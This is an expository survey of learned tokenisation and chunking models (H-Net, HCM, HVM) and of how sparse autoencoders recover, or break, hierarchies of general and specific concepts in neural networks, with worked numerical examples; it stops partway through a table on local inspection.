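Most language models receive text that a separate program has already cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes (an English letter takes one byte) and keeps merging the most frequent adjacent pair until the list of tokens reaches a chosen size. The tokens are discrete and reusable, but developers fix them before the model learns anything.

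Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, train a network to make the cuts itself. Their H-Net has a small encoder that reads every byte, a large main network that works only on chunks, and a small decoder that predicts the next byte. A router between the encoder and the main network gives each position t a score:

pₜ = ½(1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁))

Here q and k are learned transformations of the encoder's vectors for the current byte and the previous one, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. A new chunk starts when the score is at least 0.5. If q and k point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8, the score is 0.1 and the chunk continues. A cosine of −0.6 gives a score of 0.8, which starts a new chunk. Only the encoder's vector for the first byte of each chunk goes on to the main network.

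A boundary, like a code, is all or nothing, so H-Net blends each chunk with the ones before it. If P is the boundary's score and z is the main network's output for the chunk, the decoder receives

z̄ⱼ = Pⱼzⱼ + (1 − Pⱼ)z̄ⱼ₋₁

A chunk with a score of 0.95 passes through almost unchanged, while a chunk with a score of 0.5 is mixed equally with the running average of earlier chunks. A small change in the score therefore makes a small change in the prediction, so training can adjust the boundaries to improve predictions. When Hwang and colleagues removed this smoothing, the number of chunks fluctuated severely during training and the predictions worsened.

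Prediction doesn't determine how long chunks should be. The network could keep every byte and save no computation, or merge so many that it loses information. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a loss term that pushes the network towards a target rate of boundaries, such as one every six bytes. The developer sets roughly how many boundaries to use, and the network learns where to place them. A later variant, *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), makes the target adaptive.

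The main network can itself be an H-Net, which gives two levels of chunks. Hwang and colleagues compared these designs on English text at two scales. At each scale, all models used the same data and nearly the same amount of computation. The scores below are bits per byte, which measures prediction error (lower is better), and average accuracy on seven standard tests.

| Model | Bits per byte, smaller scale | Accuracy | Bits per byte, larger scale | Accuracy |
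|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with byte-pair tokens | 0.756 | 53.3% | 0.730 | 55.5% |
| H-Net, cut every six bytes | 0.780 | 51.6% | – | – |
| H-Net, cut at spaces and similar bytes | 0.755 | 53.4% | 0.726 | 57.1% |
| H-Net, one level of learned cuts | 0.755 | 53.6% | 0.728 | 56.2% |
| H-Net, two levels of learned cuts | 0.743 | 55.5% | 0.715 | 58.2% |

Learned cuts are clearly better than arbitrary ones, but with one level they do no better than cutting at spaces. Two levels of learned cuts do better than either, but the experiment included no two-level model with rule-based cuts, so the gain may come from the second level rather than from learning where to cut. Results on code and Chinese help to separate these explanations. On computer code, which is full of spaces, the two-level H-Net and the version that cuts at spaces were practically equal, at 0.3161 and 0.3163 (lower is better).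 On Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the learned cuts scored better, at 0.703 against 0.748. Learning where to cut seems to matter most when the text doesn't already mark its units.

The boundaries are partly recognisable. With one level, H-Net cuts English mostly at spaces, which it learned to do without labelled word boundaries. With two levels, the upper level often joins words that belong together, like "such as" and "the backbone". When Hwang and colleagues deleted the spaces, the network still often cut between words.

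These chunks are not yet symbols, because H-Net keeps no list of them. The main network receives the encoder's vector at the boundary, and that vector depends on the preceding text, so two occurrences of "such as" produce different vectors. A person can see where the network cut the text, but there is no stored "such as" to read or edit. A codebook does store reusable entries, but a grid of codes lacks the variable length of H-Net's chunks.

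Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, compared learned chunks with morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "reap" and "ing". H-Net scored below 0.1 in all 18 languages they studied, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But their H-Nets had only about three million parameters, or adjustable numbers, compared with at least 680 million in the original experiments, and H-Net's chunks can span several words, which lowers its score on this test. They also trained a model that weighs every possible segmentation of a word. Its scores ranged from about 0.26 for Telugu to 0.65 for Hindi, but it needs a list of 10,000 frequent words to start. It found the correct split of one Tamil word early in training and later replaced it with a wrong one. These results may mean that the units that best predict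 text are not the ones that carry meaning.

If so, chunks might be better judged by how well they direct computation. Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, argue that a chunk should start where the next byte is hard to predict, as it usually is at the start of a word. They divide the average difficulty at chunk starts by the average difficulty everywhere, so a score of 1 means that chunk starts are no harder to predict than average. With about a billion parameters, H-Net scored 1.2. Their version, trained to put boundaries at difficult bytes, scored 3.0 and reduced the prediction error from 0.670 to 0.657 bits per byte. At 2.2 billion parameters, H-Net scored 2.0 and their version 3.1, but the errors were almost identical, at 0.6126 and 0.6128, so better boundaries by this measure no longer helped. Neitemeier and colleagues also acknowledge that their training signal is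 circular, because the model's predictions determine which bytes count as difficult, and those predictions depend on the current boundaries.

Chunking is also difficult when a model generates text, because the end of a chunk may become apparent only when the next one begins, and the model hasn't produced that next byte yet. *The Right Byte First* (2026) notes that the H-Net team met this problem when they trained boundaries to match an existing tokeniser's. One solution, in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), is to have the model predict each byte together with whether it ends a chunk, which doubles the possible outputs from 256 to 512.

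### Building larger units by merging

Once a system has discrete units, it can look for larger ones by counting which units occur together. *Learning Structure from the Ground up* (Wu, Éltető and colleagues, 2022) proposes the Hierarchical Chunking Model (HCM), which does this with an explicit list of chunks. The list starts with the single symbols in the input. HCM reads the sequence from left to right, always taking the longest stored chunk that matches, and counts how often each chunk occurs and how often each follows another. It then tests whether neighbouring chunks occur together more often than chance would explain, merges the most frequent pair that passes into a new chunk, and reads the sequence again with the longer list.

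For example, A and B each make up a third of the 12 letters in the string ABCABCABDABC. If the letters were in random order, AB would make up about one in nine of the 11 adjacent pairs, or 1.2 of them, but it occurs four times.

| Stage | How HCM reads the string | Units | Most frequent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C A B C A B D A B C | 12 | A then B, 4 times |
| AB stored | AB C AB C AB D AB C | 8 | AB then C, 3 times |
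| ABC stored | ABC ABC AB D ABC | 5 | every pair occurs once |

Each merge shortens the string by the number of times the pair occurred, so 12 becomes 8 and then 5.

The test is the chi-square test of independence. For a pair such as A and B, HCM sorts all adjacent pairs into four groups: A then B, A then something else, something else then B, and neither. It compares each observed count with the count expected if the two units were independent:

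χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

A total above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. AB reaches 11.0, the highest value possible with 11 pairs, because B always follows A and nothing else comes before B. After the first merge, AB followed by C reaches 3.94, just above the threshold.

A string of 12 letters is too short for this test. In the last row of the table, AB then D scores 4.0 and would pass after a single occurrence. HCM's separate stopping test, which covers all pairs at once, would already have ended the process after the first merge. The second merge shows how the rule works, but HCM would need a longer sequence to justify that merge.

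Byte-pair encoding uses a simpler criterion, frequency alone. In the paper's *Supplementary Information* (2022), Wu and colleagues explain that this method can merge unrelated units. Suppose nine in ten symbols in a random string are X. The pair XX then makes up 81 per cent of all pairs, even though each symbol is independent of the next. Byte-pair encoding would merge the pair immediately, whereas the independence test would normally reject the merge.

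HCM records its merges in a graph, with arrows from A and B to AB, and from AB and C to ABC. The graph is a part-whole hierarchy that a person can read one node at a time. Wu and colleagues point out that someone could also adjust the chunks by hand before training. The graph also makes some effects of earlier learning predictable. An HCM moved to a new environment learned faster than a fresh one if the new sequences contained chunks it already had, and did worse at first if they didn't.

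Wu and colleagues prove that, as the sequence grows without limit, HCM recovers exactly the graph that generated it. The proof assumes that the generator also joins chunks in pairs, that each new chunk is the most probable combination available, and that the generator never places two chunks side by side if together they would form another chunk. Real-world data may not meet these assumptions.

They also compared HCM with a small recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. On sequences from random graphs, HCM needed less data than the network to come close to the true chunk frequencies, and its lead grew with the number of chunks in the graph. The test favoured HCM because the sequences met its assumptions exactly. The network also had only one pass through the data, three symbols at a time, while HCM could reread the whole sequence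 after every merge. The result shows how much data the right assumptions can save, but not how HCM would compare with a well-trained network.

The evidence from people is more independent. In an earlier experiment, 47 people pressed keys in response to a sequence made of the chunk ABC and the single item D in random order. Their reaction times showed how far ahead they were anticipating. People began to form longer chunks early in the sequence, as HCM did, while the recurrent network took about 300 steps to start. HCM's predictions also tracked reaction times more closely than those of the recurrent network or PARSER, an older chunking model. Wu and colleagues set HCM's forgetting rate much higher here than in their other experiments, so the match depends partly on that setting.

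### Leaving a slot open

HCM stores ABC and ABD as separate chunks. It can record that both contain AB, but not that C and D play the same role in them. Wu, Dayan and colleagues (2024), in *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences*, add variables to represent this shared role. Their Hierarchical Variable Model (HVM) looks for different chunks that occur between the same neighbours.

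In a longer string like ABCABCABDABC, both C and D would appear between one AB and the next. HVM lists everything that follows AB and everything that precedes it, then keeps the items on both lists. If there are neither too few nor too many of these items, and their combined frequency is high enough, it creates a variable V that stands for C or D. It then stores AB–V–AB as a new chunk, which can be merged with other chunks and contain further variables. HVM also merges two variables if they have the same neighbours, and deletes chunks and variables it no longer uses.

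The variable adds a simple is-a hierarchy to HCM's part-whole hierarchy, since C and D are now both kinds of V. It also resembles a role that different fillers can occupy. But V is a list of chunks that HVM has already processed, so an unfamiliar E between two ABs would not count as a V until HVM had added it to the list. The rule that turns LeftOf(x, y) into RightOf(y, x), by contrast, applies even to new objects.

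Wu and colleagues used 1,000-character samples of text to compare the two models with LZ78, a standard compression algorithm that also builds a dictionary as it reads. The table gives the compressed length as a fraction of the original, followed by the approximate number of dictionary entries.

| Text | LZ78 | HCM | HVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with children | 0.38, 340 entries | 0.51, 50 entries | 0.36, 60 entries |
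| British National Corpus | 0.39, 370 entries | 0.65, 60 entries | 0.50, 80 entries |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.39, 370 entries | 0.69, 60 entries | 0.54, 120 entries |
| Film and television subtitles | 0.41, 390 entries | 0.74, 70 entries | 0.63, 70 entries |

HVM compressed every text more than HCM did, and its dictionary was far smaller than LZ78's. LZ78 still produced shorter text in three out of four cases. The comparison also favors HVM, because a V in its compressed text doesn't record whether C or D occurred, while LZ78 can restore the original exactly. Wu and colleagues present this as a trade-off, since more layers of abstraction lose more detail but also gave HVM better predictions on sequences it hadn't seen.

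To find out whether people form such variables, Wu and colleagues asked 112 participants to memorise sequences of 12 colours. One group saw the same sequence in all 40 training trials. For the other group, the second, sixth and tenth colours varied at random among the same three colours, while the other nine stayed fixed. Both groups then memorised sequences that put the nine fixed colours in a new order but kept the three variable positions. The group that had trained with variables recalled these sequences faster. Recall times correlated with HVM's estimates of how surprising each sequence was, at 0.86 in training and 0.70 afterwards.

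HCM, which has no variables, also processed the new sequences more easily after training with the variable positions. Chunks alone can therefore produce the group difference, so it is weak evidence that people use variables.

Wu and colleagues gave the same sequences, written as letters, to GPT-2, three versions of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3. Examples with variable positions did not make the new sequences easier for any of these language models. The result is old, and developers have long since replaced these models. The test may also have put the models at a disadvantage compared with people, who had seen 12 distinct colours. A tokeniser can join several letters into one token, so the variable position may not have been a separate unit for the model.

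HVM has other limits. A variable can't come at the beginning or end of a chunk, so "AB followed by V" is not a possible chunk. HVM also can't represent two chunks separated by a varying number of others. What it learns later depends on what it learned first. There may also be no single correct set of chunks and variables to find, because different sets can generate the same sequences.

### Useless chunks, costly searches and new viewpoints

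"Of the" is among the most frequent word pairs in English, and its words occur together far more often than chance would explain. It passes every test described so far, yet it is not a concept. Similarly, in the short string, C followed by A scores 6.5 on the independence test, well above the threshold, although the pair consists of the end of one chunk and the beginning of the next. HCM avoids chunking C with A only because AB is more frequent and is chunked first.

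One remedy is to count the symbols needed to write both the shortened string and the definitions of its chunks, and to keep a chunk only if it lowers the total. The original string has 12 symbols. Storing AB reduces the total to 8 + 2 = 10, and then storing ABC as AB plus C reduces it to 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. A pair that occurs only twice isn't worth storing, because replacing it saves two symbols and defining it takes two. This method removes chance repetitions, but it still keeps "of the" because the phrase is so common.

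Different sets of chunks can also have the same total. Defining ABC directly as three letters, with no separate AB, gives a string of six units and a definition of three, which again makes 9, but only the description with AB records that ABC and ABD share a part. To choose between the two descriptions, a system would need a criterion based on what the chunks are for. Chase and Simon thought that a chess master's chunks also bring plausible moves to mind, which is a reason to remember one group of pieces and not another. HCM and HVM have no such criterion, and H-Net's only criterion is how well its chunks help it predict the next byte.

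Even with an agreed measure for comparing sets of chunks, finding the best set is hard. In *The Smallest Grammar Problem* (2005), Charikar, Lehman and colleagues define a grammar as a set of definitions that generates exactly one string, and prove that finding the smallest grammar for a given string is NP-hard. This means that no known method can find it for every string without the work growing explosively as strings get longer. Finding a grammar within a very small fraction of a per cent of the smallest size is also NP-hard.

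HCM avoids the search by making one merge at a time and never reconsidering the alternatives. Its rule of reading the longest chunk first is a similar shortcut. If its dictionary contains AB, BCDE and the single letters, it reads ABCDE as AB, C, D, E, although A, BCDE would use half as many chunks. HVM arranges its chunks in a tree by their opening symbols, so the time to find one is proportional to the depth of the tree rather than the size of the dictionary. This speeds up reading but doesn't improve the choice of chunks. H-Net adjusts its boundaries gradually instead of searching, which works on far more data but doesn't guarantee the best boundaries.

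Recognizing an object from a new point of view is harder still. Wu and colleagues applied HCM to images of 5 by 5 pixels and to a short animation of a squid, 25 pixels square, in which it found chunks for parts of the squid's face and for the movement of a tentacle. Each chunk consists of particular values at particular pixels, so HCM would have to learn a 2 by 2 square 16 times, once for each place it can appear in the smaller images. If a solid object turns, almost every pixel may change, and the new view may share nothing with the old chunk that HCM could count.

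Variables could help in some cases. HVM could put the front and side views of a cup under one variable if both follow the sight of a reaching hand and come before the sight of a lifted cup. It would still have to encounter each view in that setting before it could recognise that view. The *Supplementary Information* describes another approach, in which a function first rewrites sequences such as ABBAAABBB and CDDCCCDDD in a common form so that HCM can find the pattern they share. This works for exchanged letters because a person can specify the function, which no one can do for every object that might appear in a photograph.

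Training may lead a neural network to give different views of a cup similar vectors, so Wu and colleagues suggest running HCM on a network's hidden activity instead of on raw pixels. The chunker would then depend on the similarities the network had already learned.

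## Hierarchies of general and specific concepts in trained networks

The similarities a network learns may already order concepts from general to specific. A language model could represent corgis, greyhounds and shih tzus as three unrelated patterns, or it could use one pattern for "dog" and add something to it for each breed. In the second case, a rule about dogs would need to match only one pattern. Some evidence suggests that networks do arrange concepts this way. Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding concepts in a network, often fail to recover this arrangement because their training rewards breaking it up.

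### One direction for dogs, a triangle for breeds

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models represent a category in two ways. One direction in the activations indicates whether the category applies at all, such as whether something is a dog. A separate subspace with few dimensions contains a point for each kind of dog, and these points are the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, summarise the result as a sum:

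corgi = dog + (corgi given dog)

Suppose an activation vector has three numbers. "Dog" contributes to the first, and the breeds form a triangle in the other two:

| Breed | From "dog" | From the breed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| corgi | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| greyhound | (2, 0, 0) | (0, −0.5, 0.87) | (2, −0.5, 0.87) |
| shih tzu | (2, 0, 0) | (0, −0.5, −0.87) | (2, −0.5, −0.87) |

The first number is 2 for every breed, so a rule about dogs can use that number alone. Adding (0, −1.5, 0.87) changes the corgi's vector into the greyhound's and leaves the first number unchanged. HVM's variables covered only chunks it had already processed, but here an unfamiliar breed would count as a dog if the network made its first number 2. The sum represents a corgi as a kind of dog, but it contains no roles, so it doesn't help represent a corgi chasing a greyhound.

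Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, looked for this geometry in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In each of three examples, they took a general feature, collected activations on which its more specific features were active, and plotted those activations in the two dimensions in which they varied most. In two examples, each specific feature's vector pointed towards its own cluster of activations. In the third, one vector pointed the opposite way, which the researchers attribute to overlapping features or to the plot's failure to separate them. Three examples from one small model are weak support for a general claim, but they are consistent with this geometry.

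### Why sparsity rewards a broken hierarchy

Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary has features for specific concepts but none for the general concept that covers them. For example, it might have separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation. Feature absorption, which is harder to spot, occurs when the general feature exists but is inactive on cases that a more specific feature covers. A feature for female names might respond to "Mary" and "Jane" but not to "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature.

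Suppose 30 of 100 tennis pictures show a racket. A dictionary that keeps the hierarchy activates a "tennis" feature for all 100 pictures and a "racket" feature for the 30 that show one. Another dictionary could use its racket feature to represent both concepts.

| Dictionary | Tennis feature | Racket feature | Total activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy kept | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Tennis folded into racket | 70 | 30 | 100 |

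Both dictionaries reconstruct the pictures equally well. Suppose tennis contributes (1, 0) to the activation vector and a racket contributes (0, 1), so that a tennis picture with a racket is (1, 1). The first dictionary needs two features to write this vector, while the second needs only one, which points along (1, 1). The second dictionary can compute its tennis feature as the vector's first number minus its second, with negative results set to zero. The result is 1 for tennis pictures without a racket and 0 for those with one, so the feature misses the 30 per cent of tennis pictures that include a racket.

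Many autoencoders allow only a fixed number of active features per input, so folding frees a place for another feature. If training instead penalises the summed strengths of the features, and every feature's direction has length 1, each racket picture adds 2 to the penalty with the first dictionary and √2, about 1.41, with the second. The total penalties are then 130 and about 112. The reduction is smaller, but folding never gives a higher penalty than keeping the hierarchy, because the length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths.

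Someone who looked at the pictures that most strongly activate the tennis feature would still label it "tennis". But a rule that infers "sport" from "tennis" would fail on every racket picture, and deleting the feature would not change how those pictures are reconstructed.

Splitting can follow from the same arithmetic. If each of 100 tennis pictures showed exactly one of a racket, a ball or a net, keeping the hierarchy would take 200 activations, one general and one specific for each picture. Using only the three specific features would take 100. Cao and colleagues note that splitting gets worse with larger dictionaries, which makes sense if each specific feature needs its own place in the dictionary.

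The standard test for both faults comes from *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) and uses the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always known. "Starts with S" is the general concept, and individual words are the specific ones. The test trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to find the features that best identify each letter. It counts how often a letter's features are inactive on words that begin with that letter. For splitting, it checks whether adding a second feature identifies the letter better by more than a set amount.

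Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that splitting features more finely is not a general solution for hierarchical concepts. They treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when a group of features, all active together, can pick out exactly that set. In a common type of autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a group of features selects a region that contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Suppose the racket pictures lie at both ends of a line and other tennis pictures lie between them. Any group of features that covers all the racket pictures also covers the ones in between, however large the dictionary. Two groups, one for each end, could cover the rackets, but then no single unit would stand for "racket".

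### Making general features pay their way

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. Cao and colleagues trained a version with four nested sets, made up of the first 1,536 features, the first 4,608, the first 13,824 and all 24,576. Each set must reconstruct the input on its own.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "tennis" but not "racket". If "tennis" is active on a racket picture, this dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If "tennis" is inactive, the squared error is 2. Over the 30 racket pictures, absorption adds 30 to the training loss, which may outweigh the benefit of fewer activations. This protection requires the two features to enter at different levels, so nothing prevents absorption if both are among the first 1,536.

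Muchane and colleagues build the hierarchy into the autoencoder itself. Their H-SAE has a top-level dictionary of general concepts, and each feature in it has its own small autoencoder, called an expert. The expert projects the input into a subspace of a few dimensions and activates one specific feature there. The output is the sum of the general and specific contributions, as in the formula for "corgi". An expert runs only if its general feature is active, so a "racket" feature in the tennis expert can't replace "tennis", though a separate top-level feature for rackets still could.

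Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2-2B, a small language model. The H-SAEs reconstructed these vectors better than standard autoencoders with the same number of top-level features, and showed less absorption on the first-letter test. The researchers also looked for duplicate features in different languages. They had a language model translate 1,000 English passages, then compared the eight most active features at the end of each version. On average, the English and French versions shared 3.8 of these features in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard autoencoder. The French and Spanish versions shared 5.1 and 4.4, respectively.

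The specific features often make sense. A general feature for airports has specific features for American airports and for airport size, and one for question words has specific features for "what", "where" and "who". But the hierarchy mixes is-a relations with other kinds. It places "divorce" under "marriage" and "Stanford" under "Bay Area", although a divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is a place within the Bay Area. Training rewards any specific feature that occurs together with the general one and improves the reconstruction, whether or not the two have an is-a relation.

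Tree SAE also lets a specific feature be active only if its assigned general feature is, but its hierarchy can have several levels and the assignments can change during training. Cao and colleagues designed it after finding that co-activation is poor evidence of a hierarchy. Earlier methods counted feature A as the parent of feature B if A was active almost every time B was. By that standard, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" was the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was weakly active on political words. Another feature, which had no recognisable meaning, was active on a fifth of all words and so counted as the parent of almost any other feature.

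They therefore add a requirement about direction. A probe finds the direction d\* that best identifies the inputs on which the child feature is active. If p and c are the directions of the parent and child features, the pair's score is the smaller of two inner products:

S = min(d\* · p, d\* · c)

If d\* is (0.8, 0.6, 0), a parent at (1, 0, 0) and a child at (0, 1, 0) have inner products with it of 0.8 and 0.6, so the pair scores 0.6, the smaller of the two. With an unrelated parent at (0, 0, 1), the pair would score 0. Direction alone isn't enough, because a feature for number prefixes such as "mon" and "poly" matched the direction for "Monday" better than the time feature did.

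To encourage such pairs, Tree SAE trains each level, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the input. When specific features stop activating, it moves them under general features that still have a large reconstruction error. On GPT-2 small, it roughly matched Matryoshka autoencoders on splitting and absorption and reconstructed the activations better. It also found substantially more pairs in which both features were among the five closest to the child's probe, but this comparison favours Tree SAE because its training loss encourages what the test measures. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that many of its features never activate and that some of its pairs still fail the direction test.

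### Splitting concepts that people have labelled

Another approach starts with human labels. A concept embedding model predicts labelled concepts and then uses them to perform its main task, such as identifying a bird. For each concept it computes one vector for the case where the concept is present, c⁺, and another for the case where it is absent, c⁻. It then mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

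ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

Hierarchical Concept Embedding Models (HiCEMs) add more specific concepts below the labelled ones. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes how they do this without further annotation. A sparse autoencoder finds features in the vectors for one labelled concept, and those features supply labels for training a new model. The paper introduces Deep-HiCEM, which repeats this at a second level, so a model might discover "apple" and then "red apple". The original labels fix the top-level concepts, because training penalises a low "fruit" output for an apple.

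Hill and colleagues tested the models on five image datasets. They withheld some human concepts from training and checked whether the concepts the models discovered matched the withheld ones. The concept scores in the table are the probability that the model ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The task scores are accuracies. The ordinary network predicts the answer without using concepts.

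| Images | Concepts, HiCEM | Concepts, Deep-HiCEM | Task, HiCEM | Task, Deep-HiCEM | Task, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Shapes | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Birds | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Animals | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Computer-drawn kitchens | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Adding a second level of discovered concepts barely reduces accuracy. However, the concept scores are inflated because Hill and colleagues excluded every discovered concept that didn't match a withheld one with a score above 0.7. Only the kitchens had labels for testing the second level, and most of the withheld concepts at that level had a match, with an average score of 0.79. Correcting a discovered concept by hand improved the model's answers in some cases but had no effect or made them worse in others.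 HiCEMs also need people to choose useful general concepts first, which sparse autoencoders are meant to make unnecessary.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Each of these projects judged its hierarchy by its own standards. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common set of seven requirements, each with a score that needs no human labels. The paper includes relations looser than "is a", such as a tennis racket being a specific aspect of tennis. In the table, the parent is the general feature and its children are the more specific ones.

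| Requirement | What it demands | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A feature stands for a concept people can understand | Average similarity of the images that activate it, weighted by strength |
| Hierarchical abstractness | The child is more specific than the parent | Share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | Children of one parent are related | Average similarity between the children's typical images |
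| Activation implication | An active child comes with an active parent | Share of the child's inputs on which the parent is active |
| Activation dominance | The parent is usually at least as strong as the child | Share of inputs on which this holds when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | An active parent often comes with an active child | Share of the parent's inputs on which at least one child is active |
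| Conditional correlation | A stronger child comes with a stronger parent | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest active child |

In the tennis example, the dictionary that keeps the hierarchy scores 1 (30/30) for implication and 0.3 (30/100) for refinement. The dictionary with the folded feature scores 0 for both. Grandien and colleagues call this case hard absorption. The last requirement is meant to detect a soft form, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger.

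Partial folding would produce soft absorption. Suppose the racket feature points along (0.5, 1), so that it includes half of "tennis". The tennis feature then has to supply less as the racket becomes more prominent:

| Picture | Tennis strength | Racket strength |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| (1, 1.6) | 0.2 | 1.79 |

Both features are active in all three pictures, so implication is perfect. But the parent is the stronger feature in only one of them, and the rank correlation is −1. At (1, 2) the tennis strength would reach zero, which is hard absorption. On the middle picture, the strengths sum to 1.62, compared with 2 for the full hierarchy and 1.41 for complete folding, so a penalty on strength falls with every step towards absorption.

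Grandien and colleagues compared the three scores that don't depend on co-activation with the category tree of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By the abstractness score, the child category was more specific than its parent in 94 per cent of the tree's links, so this score tracks a hierarchy that people made.

### What the comparison found

Grandien and colleagues tested six kinds of autoencoder on the activations of three networks that process images: CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text; DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone; and Gemma-4 E2B, a small language model that also accepts images. Each autoencoder had about 6,144 features and kept the 64 most active for each input. The six were a standard autoencoder, the H-SAE, two Matryoshka versions, EWG-SAE and a matching-pursuit autoencoder. One Matryoshka version nests dictionaries of different sizes.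 The other uses the whole dictionary but must reconstruct the input with 64 active features, with 128, and so on up to all 6,144. EWG-SAE divides the dictionary into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. The matching-pursuit autoencoder chooses features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones did not.

Only the H-SAE has explicit links between parent and child features. For the others, Grandien and colleagues linked a parent to a child if the parent was active at least 90 per cent of the time the child was active. They then removed small isolated groups, features with too many children and redundant links. The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP. Level 1 contains the most general concepts.

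| Autoencoder | Variance not reconstructed | Features in the hierarchy | Deepest level | Features at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.0% | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 13.6% | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 10.7% | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2% | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 11.5% | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 6.1% | 0 | – | – |

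Most of the hierarchies are shallow, with almost every feature at level 1 or 2 in all but the nested-sparsity version. Matching pursuit reconstructs the activations best but has no hierarchy, probably because once it has chosen one feature, a similar one can explain little of what remains. When Grandien and colleagues linked its features by a different measure, the parent was active on only 12 per cent of the inputs that activated the child, and the child was the more specific feature in only 3 per cent of links.

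About a third of the standard autoencoder's features formed a hierarchy with high scores for abstractness and sibling similarity, which is better than its critics might expect. It scored poorly on dominance, refinement and correlation, so the right concepts were often there but didn't activate together consistently. The 90 per cent rule had already excluded the worst cases of hard absorption, since a parent that is inactive on most of a child's inputs is never linked to it. EWG-SAE was no better than the standard version. Nested dictionaries improved co-activation, but their features were mostly vague, and children were more specific than their parents no more often than chance.

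Grandien and colleagues' results for the H-SAE conflict with those of Muchane and colleagues. Parent and child features were active together, as the design requires, but the images that activated a child had little more in common than images chosen at random, and the children were almost never more specific than their parents. Under a parent feature for kitchens and living rooms, the children had no clear connection to either. The difference may come from the data, since Muchane and colleagues trained on a billion vectors from text, and Grandien and colleagues had far fewer images. But Muchane and colleagues judged what the children meant mainly from displayed examples, so their evidence about meaning is weaker. Neither team tested Tree SAE, and the results on GPT-2 don't show how it would have scored in these tests.

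The nested-sparsity version had the deepest hierarchy and more consistent co-activation, perhaps because its looser levels allow "tennis" and "racket" to be active together. Some of that depth may come from near-duplicates, since about 1,700 of its features had a sibling active on more than half of the inputs that activated either one. Specificity rose clearly from level 1 to level 2 but hardly changed below that.

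Its better examples are still recognisable. One group contains birds, with chickens at a lower level and roosters, hens and eggs below them. It also includes angels, presumably because of their wings. A feature for "pool" covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look different, but CLIP learned from captions, which use the same word for them. A less successful group, automatically labelled "asheville", combines birds against the sky with plants and the moon.

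Soft absorption occurred in every method that produced a hierarchy. The average correlation between parents and children was positive in each method, but many groups had a negative correlation. Those groups are the clearest evidence, because a low positive correlation could arise without absorption. For example, a tennis feature that was equally strong in every tennis picture would have no correlation with the racket feature, even though nothing was suppressing it. Dominance has a similar weakness. Grandien and colleagues point out that a network's confidence that a picture shows an egg may reasonably be higher than its confidence that the egg came from a chicken.

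The pattern was broadly the same for all three networks, which suggests that the problem comes from how the autoencoders are trained and not from what the networks represent. The lack of a proper "tennis" feature in a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. Grandien and colleagues suggest relaxing the sparsity requirement, since a dictionary that uses more features at once may be more useful if its general and specific features activate together.

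## Inspecting one concept at a time

Finding a feature can also mislead, because it is easy to label it "tennis" after looking at a few inputs that activate it and be wrong about what it does. Absorption is one cause of such mistakes.

Local inspection is reading what one stored concept means without understanding the whole model. A person can do this with the symbolic rule that LeftOf(x, y) implies RightOf(y, x). In a network, "this pattern means tennis" can be interpreted as three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

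| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The pattern occurs when the concept is present | Counts of hits and false alarms on new examples |
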